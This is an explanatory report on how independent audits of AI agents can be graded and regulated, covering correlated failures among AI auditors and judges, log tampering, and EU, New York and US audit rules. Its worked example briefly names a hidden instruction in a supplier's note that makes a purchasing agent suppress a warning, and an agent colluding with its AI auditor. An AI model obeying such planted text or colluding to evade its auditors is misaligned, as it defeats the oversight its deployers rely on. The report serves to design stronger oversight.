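| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model family and version, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Some components still shared, such as the tools | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | A different vendor's model and different tools | Signed records in a tamper-evident log with outside witnesses |
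| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who can enforce access | Several vendors' models, plus an ordinary program for the most important checks | Records from attested execution |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an audit with grades of 3, 3 and 0 gets 0, even though its average is 2. If the vendor can rewrite its log, even an honest auditor with excellent tools may be examining a false record, and a vendor with something to hide would tamper with the log. The evidence grade is likewise set by the weakest record an opinion relies on, so if one of four records is an ordinary vendor log, the grade can't exceed 1.

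When a vendor won't disclose which model its agent runs on, the technology grade can't exceed 1, because nobody can establish that the auditor's model is different. The protocol applies the same grades to any AI agent that helps with the audit, and a named person has to sign the opinion.

The scale fits some cases badly. It puts managerial and financial independence in one column, though IEEE 1012 treats them separately. The evidence grades depend on signatures and cryptographic proofs, so a bank statement, which may have neither, has no obvious grade even though the vendor can't edit it. A certifier who applied the scale literally could give the wholesaler's best record a low grade. The grades also describe who could have changed a record but not what it covers, so the November 2026 revision requires every important record to state its scope.

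### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The technology grade is based on the problem of correlated failure, since even programs written by different people can share blind spots. In N-version programming, several teams each write a version of the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any given pair will fail together on only one input in a million.

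John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at the two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After passing 200 tests, each program ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

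Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching can't explain them. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

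Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students argued that better development methods would have prevented most of this. Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a group led by a NASA researcher, which included one of the critics, reached the same conclusion as they had, with programs developed by a method close to the critics' own.

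Voting did reduce failures in the experiment. A single program failed on an average of about 700 inputs per million, and three programs voting together failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the three together would have failed on about one input per million.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Voting also reduced average failures per million from 387 for one program to 131 for three.

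Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An auditor with a different model could therefore still repeat the agent's mistake if the wholesaler's policy is unclear. In that case, rewriting the policy would help more than changing the model.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Panels of AI judges are less diverse than they look. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The panel turned out to be worth about 2.18 independent judges, according to a formula from survey statistics:

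n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In the formula, k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which was 0.391. For nine judges, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

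Kohli found similar results on two other sets of sentences and on a task of choosing the better of two answers. But none of these tasks is much like an audit, and a third of the items were among those people disagreed about most. Checking whether an account number matches the one on file leaves less room for a shared misjudgement.

A judge may also be too generous to an agent that runs on the same model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so a certifier can't solve the problem by concealing the agent's identity.

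A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so its ratings need to be compared with those of outside judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises simpler measures for confusing this kind of preference with bias. The bias also varies widely. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to favour other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *UDA* (2025), the bias ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, so some judges underrated their own answers. A certifier would have to test the particular judge it plans to use.

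Experiments with planted errors are closer to auditing, and their results are mixed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, all apparently written by one Claude model. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with one by another developer's model raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining models from different developers. A cheap model from another developer did no better than the Claude model.

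*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence for combining models from different vendors. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI looked for defects planted in a set of instructions for AI agents. Each vendor's model missed different defects, but together they found them all.

### From a shared cause to 5.9%

Reliability engineers account for shared causes with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables the backup. Suppose each of a factory's two pumps fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together 1 time in 10,000. With a beta factor of 10%, shared causes such as a flood disable both about 1 time in 1,000.

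Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to an agent and an auditor that run on the same technology. They assume that each misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a shared cause. With 10,000 faults, the calculation runs as follows:

1. A shared cause hides 900 faults from both the agent and the auditor (90% of 10%).
2. The agent misses another 100 for reasons of its own, which makes 1,000 in total.
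3. The auditor's own separate misses are rare, at about 1.1% of the remaining faults, so it catches about 99 of those 100.
4. It has therefore caught 99 of the 1,000 faults that the agent missed, or 9.9%.
5. If the auditor is an internal team that reports what it finds with a probability of 0.6, about 59 of the 1,000 come to light, or 5.9%.

Someone who assumed independence would have expected the auditor to catch 900 of the 1,000 faults. Hiring more auditors of the same kind would hardly help, because they would all miss the 900 faults with a shared cause.

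Different technology lowers the beta factor. With the values Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, the auditor catches 29.0% of the agent's misses at technology grade 1, 50.9% at grade 2 and 85.9% at grade 3.

### Eight audits of one purchasing agent

Their example is an agent that matches invoices with purchase orders and delivery records, much like the wholesaler's. They consider four faults: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice carries altered payee details, an operator alters the agent's log afterwards, and the agent colludes with an AI auditor.

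Each percentage below is the share of the agent's missed faults that an audit would both find and report, given the assumed values. The last column shows this share for whichever of the four faults the audit handles worst, which is the relevant figure if someone can choose how to cheat.

| Audit | Control, technology, evidence | Overall grade | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Worst case |
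|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, agent's model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% |
| External firm, agent's model family, tamper-evident log | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Regulator's appointee, different technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
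| External firm with grade 2 throughout | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| External firm, different technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's appointee, different technology, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

The external firm that uses the agent's own model family would find only 8.9% of the missed faults, while the internal team with different technology and attested records would find 51.6%. The regulator's appointee with only the provider's logs does very well on the two invoice faults but scores zero in the worst case, because an operator who can rewrite the log may remove all the evidence.

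The zero follows from the assumption that ordinary logs contain no trace of two of the faults, so it holds whatever percentages are chosen. For the same reason, if an audit starts at grade 1 on everything, raising its control or technology grade to 3 adds nothing in the worst case, while raising its evidence grade adds 17.4 points. This supports getting better records before changing the auditor.

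The duplicate invoice is the easiest fault to deal with. At technology grade 3, an ordinary program finds every duplicate by comparing the invoices and payee details, so only a failure to report can lower the score.

### How far the assumptions hold

Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the miss rate from 2% to 30% and narrowed the gaps between the beta factors for the four technology grades by up to 75%. Higher overall grades still tended to go with better worst-case results, but the order of the eight audits changed once the gaps shrank by half or more. The 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% across the values they consider plausible for the beta factor and the reporting probability.

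Some evidence conflicts with these assumptions. In Sion and April's experiment with planted programming faults, the builder's own tests missed about 15% of the faults, and the same model in a fresh conversation missed about 5%. Even if the builder had also missed all of that 5%, the fresh verifier would have caught two-thirds of the builder's misses, far more than the assumed 9.9%. A beta factor of 90% therefore looks much too high for some kinds of fault, although two copies of a model may well fall for the same hidden instruction more consistently than they miss the same programming fault.

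The reporting probabilities may be too high. The table's figures imply a probability of 0.9 for an external firm paid by the company it audits. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the polluting plants reported about one violation in eight. At that rate, the external firm with different technology and attested records would reveal about 10% of the missed faults, not 77.3%. Pollution audits are a distant comparison, but both pieces of evidence suggest that the table overstates the importance of technology and understates the importance of who appoints and pays the auditor.

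The overall grade also misranks some audits even if the chosen values are right. The internal team with attested records gets grade 1 and scores 51.6% in the worst case. The external firm with grade 2 throughout, the suggested minimum for high-risk agents, scores 45.8%. The regulator's appointee who reads provider logs gets grade 1 but does worse in the worst case than the external firm with the agent's model family, which gets grade 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, with the overall grade only as a summary.

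Their November revision corrects or weakens several other claims. In the September version, they defended the lowest-grade rule mainly because it rarely makes an audit look better than it is. In that version's simulation, the rule overstated worst-case performance in 26.5% of cases, compared with 92.2% for an average of the three grades. In the revision, they accept that other rules also rarely overstate worst-case performance, and that multiplying the grades predicts it slightly better. They still prefer the lowest grade, partly because it is easy to read and understates performance less than those other rules.

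The revision also acknowledges that none of the four faults requires the top evidence grade, so the internal team would score the same 51.6% with a tamper-evident log that outsiders witness. Attested execution would help against records falsified before they entered the log, a fault the table leaves out.

The argument against adding more auditors of the same kind is also weaker, because data from pairs of auditors can't show why both miss the same faults. A shared cause may hide those faults from everyone, or the faults may just be harder to spot. If they are only harder to spot, a third or fourth auditor would find some of them.

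The calculation leaves out false alarms. An auditor who flags a hundred sound payments for every bad one scores as well as one who flags only the bad ones, so more auditing always looks better. It also leaves out faults that human auditors find by themselves, which makes it a poor guide for a firm whose staff recheck invoices by hand.

The September version disclosed that its author was a founder of an early-stage company working on agent auditing, though the company sold no product based on the protocol.

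### An experiment to replace the assumptions

No one has yet measured the beta factor for an agent and its auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a fault-injection study, in which researchers would plant known faults in test agents and count how many the agents and their auditors miss. The faults would include the four in the example and records falsified before they enter the log. AI auditors at all four technology grades would examine the same agents.

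The researchers would estimate a separate beta factor for each kind of fault and each pair of agent and auditor, and check whether the technology grade predicts it. They would also test panels of three or more auditors with the same technology, because at least three are needed to distinguish a shared cause from faults that are just hard to detect. To measure false alarms, they would include cases without faults.

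Such a study would have to be fairly large. If an agent misses 10% of planted faults, 1,000 faults of one kind produce only about 100 misses to test an auditor on. If the auditor caught 10 of those 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would be roughly 5% to 17%. That is precise enough to distinguish the assumed 9.9% from 29.0%, but detecting smaller differences would take more faults.

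Certisyn, a company that supplies verification infrastructure, has published a test of its own instrument with some of these features. The test covered 2,940 evaluations of 60 cases, and the instrument raised no false alarms on 60 clean ones. But the faults were different, and the test did not involve auditing an AI agent. Certisyn also gave itself grade 2 for control and evidence, while acknowledging that this is only a self-assessment.

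The proposed study would not show how often auditors report what they find. That would take an experiment more like the one in Gujarat.

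## What laws and standards require of assessors and records

The law leaves the wholesaler largely free to decide who checks its invoice agent. The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and does not include approving suppliers' invoices among them. The wholesaler would face stricter rules if it opened a warehouse in Rotterdam and bought a second agent from the same vendor to shortlist job applicants, because the AI Act treats that agent as high-risk. New York City would require a yearly outside audit of a similar agent.

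| Instrument | What it covers | Outside assessor | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most listed uses | Hiring, credit, education and others | No, the provider assesses itself | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition and similar uses | Yes, unless the provider fully applies European standards | 2 December 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's AI management system | Yes, for an accredited certificate | Voluntary, available now |
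| Local Law 144 | Automated hiring tools in New York City | Yes, every year | July 2023 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Yes, every year | 2028 |
| White House accord | The most advanced models of six companies | Yes, but voluntary | Signed September 2026 |

### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

A provider (roughly, the platform vendor) must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out two ways to do this. In the first, called internal control, the provider assesses the system itself. In the second, a notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by a national authority, examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation.

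The hiring agent falls under internal control, as do systems for credit, education and most other listed uses. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process. In ISO/IEC terms, the result would be a declaration. The vendor may hire an outside certifier, but the certificate would not replace this self-assessment.

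Biometric systems are the main exception. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (the European technical standards written to support the Act) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If neither exists, they must use a notified body, so more of these providers would need outside assessors if the standards were delayed. For AI built into products such as lifts or medical devices, existing product law determines who assesses it.

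The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors (a condition that AEF-1 lacks) and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its assessors may take part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk systems, or sell consultancy that could compromise their judgement. But a provider may generally choose any notified body, so it can still look for a lenient one. Article 31 also doesn't address whether the assessor's tools run on the same model as the agent.

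The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changes who appoints the assessor in a few cases. If one company develops both the model and the system, and the system needs outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office takes responsibility for the assessment. The Commission gives the work to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the body performs badly. The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors in a similar way, but under the regulation the provider still pays the notified body directly. The change wouldn't affect the hiring agent, which needs no outside assessor.

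The regulation also creates a category of expertise for notified bodies that includes "Agentic AI". The category determines what a body puts in its application for designation, but it doesn't require any vendor to have an agent assessed.

The duties on high-risk systems do not bind vendors yet. The regulation moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Union attributes the delay to late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessors. A system on the market before the relevant date stays outside these rules unless its design later changes significantly. A vendor that launched its hiring agent in November 2027 might argue that none of its weekly updates was a significant change. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline in 2030.

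### What the AI Act requires of logs

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. For a hiring agent, the vendor must work out which events are relevant. It might decide that refused tool calls are irrelevant and leave them out, as SWE-agent did.

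Article 12 does not require a tamper-evident log. Another article, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. This requirement covers a hacker but not a vendor's engineer who has permission to edit the log.

The Act relies more on penalties. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to keep data, can seal records during an inspection, and can fine the company for misleading answers. These powers should deter some tampering. But inspectors would still need a checkpoint or a second record to notice that an engineer had rewritten an entry months before the inspection.

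Deployers have duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* would require the wholesaler to assign competent people to oversee the hiring agent and to monitor it "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the agent may pose a risk, the wholesaler must suspend it and inform the vendor and the authorities. But the vendor writes the instructions for use, and if it tells customers to watch the dashboard, the wholesaler could largely meet its monitoring duty by reading the vendor's own scores.

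The wholesaler must also keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* shows that the provider has the same duty for the logs it controls. On a bought platform, that is probably most of them. If the provider keeps logs for only the minimum period, an applicant rejected by the agent in January who complains in August may find that the evidence is gone.

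### The unfinished logging standards

Technical standards could make Article 12 more specific. If a provider follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. Two logging standards are in preparation. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging capabilities and a way to organise the recorded information. The European draft prEN 18229-1 refers to it and links logging practice to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, traces this division of labour to a 1991 agreement between the international and European standards bodies.

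Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it at that stage. The European draft had gone out for enquiry, when national standards bodies comment. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 for the European edition of the international standard.

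This would leave vendors of hiring agents about six months to adapt. The schedule looks unreliable, because prEN 18229-1 reached the enquiry stage more than 15 months after its due date. Another delay of that length would push publication to September 2028, after both of the Act's new deadlines.

According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the European draft covers how to implement logging and identify events worth recording, and what deployers need for monitoring. CEN-CENELEC says the international draft deals with security and privacy. The wording on security will be important to buyers because a vendor could use access controls that it runs itself to meet a general requirement to protect logs. A requirement to give customers regular checkpoints would let them detect changes made by the vendor.

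### Who may certify an AI management system

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Its main additions are that a certifier must show that its auditors understand AI systems and their risks, and must allow enough time for the audit.

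Most of the rules on independence come from the general standard. A certifier may not sell consultancy on management systems, and if it has done a client's internal audits, it must wait at least two years before certifying that client. The standard describes the client's payment as a potential threat to impartiality and requires the certifier to manage such threats, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

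ISO/IEC 42001's list of controls includes keeping event logs while a system is in use, but it doesn't require those logs to be tamper-evident, so a certified vendor may still be able to edit them.

### New York City's experience with compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants to have had an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

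The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Suppose a hiring agent shortlists 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 21% divided by 30%, or 0.70. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, however, so the employer may publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the agent.

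The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything within the audit's scope. They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. A person who left the vendor last month could qualify if they never worked on the tool. The employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor.

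The rules specify the calculation in detail but barely address whether the data are complete. If the hiring agent's log omitted 30 of the women it rejected, the auditor would see 21 women shortlisted out of 70. That is 30%, the same rate as for men, so the impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to 1.00. An auditor with no connection to the vendor could make this mistake even if they calculated the ratio correctly.

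Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.80, perhaps because employers with worse results did not publish theirs.

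The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, so an employer that says its managers give other factors more weight can conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders usually can't check this, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

For another 2024 paper, *Auditing Work*, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people who worked with the law. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

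Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

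Stricter rules on independence would probably have made little difference, because most employers never hired an auditor. A similar law for AI agents would need a clear test of which agents it covers, and someone other than the deployer to check how deployers apply that test.

### Audits of frontier developers

American lawmakers have directed most of their recent AI proposals at frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York do not require outside audits.

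**An audit of a frontier developer does not certify a customer's deployed agent.** The developer of the wholesaler's model might pass its audit every year even if the platform vendor's harness drops tool calls or the wholesaler mistakenly sets its payment cap at £50,000. The platform vendor may not need an audit if it builds its product on another company's model.

Congress is considering a broader version. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would require large developers to undergo two audits a year. The auditors would be independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed to assess AI companies. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set up the licensing scheme, while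 IAPP calls the organisations "state-licensed". The draft would also override state laws, which could displace the Illinois audits.

Accounts differ on what these organisations would examine. Nextgov describes audits of whether developers comply with transparency rules. Fathom, which promotes the idea, says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the organisations would test the models themselves, like an independent crash test. The difference matters because a developer could pass a transparency audit by accurately describing weak safeguards.

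Proposals also differ on what happens after a bad result. According to Fathom, the congressional draft would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or deter such a deployment, and OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role.

A later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how far these proposals are from everyday business agents. It defines a "critical safety incident" as unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. An ordinary business error, such as a duplicate payment for timber, falls well outside this definition.

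California's proposals could eventually matter more to ordinary vendors. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes SB 813 as letting a company volunteer for certification in a particular area, such as children's safety, in exchange for some protection from liability. AB 1405 began as a bill to create a public register of AI auditors. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the two sponsors are amending the bills to work together.

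Liability protection would give vendors a commercial reason to seek certification. But it would also weaken the threat of lawsuits, which helps keep carmakers honest when they certify their own vehicles. Offering this protection makes sense only if the certificate is harder to get than a favourable court judgment.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

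1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

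The accord creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of later legislation.

It is useful to buyers of agents mainly as a model of how to separate these jobs, since the outside auditor would examine a developer's controls and not a customer's agent. Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and ServiceNow, whose platforms run many companies' agents, are not among the signatories.

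Desai, Schellman's chief executive, complains that, like independence, the rules for who may conduct the assessments and how to handle conflicts of interest are undefined. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls and limit the audit to areas where the developer expected to do well. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business relationships before work begins, and independent reviews of their work.

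Schellman sells assessments of this kind, as a note above the article discloses, and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but its criticism is correct. The accord could have dealt with much of it by borrowing the two paragraphs of the AI Act's Article 31 that bar consultancy and ties to the provider or its competitors.

### Whether outside assessment should be compulsory

Compulsory assessment reaches vendors that would stay out of a voluntary scheme. It also protects careful vendors from being undercut by competitors that skip assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outside assessment could bring in a wider range of expertise than internal review.

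Cost is the most obvious objection, because it falls hardest on small vendors. A £60,000 assessment would cost a vendor 6% of its annual sales if those are £1 million, but only 0.006% if they are £1 billion. This would give large vendors an advantage even if they had opposed the law. Desai also warns against a process so expensive that smaller firms can't take part.

Legislators can reduce the burden by adjusting the rules to a company's size. The AI Act requires notified bodies to consider size and lets small and medium-sized companies submit simpler documentation. The Illinois law applies only to large developers. But exempting small vendors would leave out many of the companies that sell agents to businesses like the wholesaler, and a duplicate payment costs the wholesaler the same regardless of the vendor's size.

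A shortage of assessors is harder to fix. The European Union has tried to increase the supply by letting bodies that already assess regulated products also assess the AI inside them, if authorities have checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission could extend outside assessment to hiring agents and other uses that providers now assess themselves, but Article 43 requires it to consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Self-assessment may therefore continue for lack of assessors, even if it works badly.

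Requiring audits before there are enough competent assessors could lead to long waits or superficial audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology says even experts find it hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. A law that named one test too early might also lead vendors to design their agents around that test.

Lawmakers could attract more assessors by protecting them from lawsuits, which IAPP says the congressional draft would do. But assessors would then have less to lose by overlooking a serious fault, and so less reason to be strict. The AI Act instead generally requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance.

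The arguments about cost and entrenchment are plausible, but little direct evidence shows how large these effects would be for AI agents. Better evidence from New York suggests that a duty to hire an auditor achieves little without a clear scope, access to data and active enforcement.

Rules about records would be cheaper to introduce than compulsory audits. A law could require every platform vendor to let customers export complete sessions and to send them an hourly checkpoint of the log. Even a small vendor could afford to send checkpoints, which are only a few dozen bytes each, and the law could take effect without waiting for more assessors. Customers could then detect rewritten entries, though not omitted ones.
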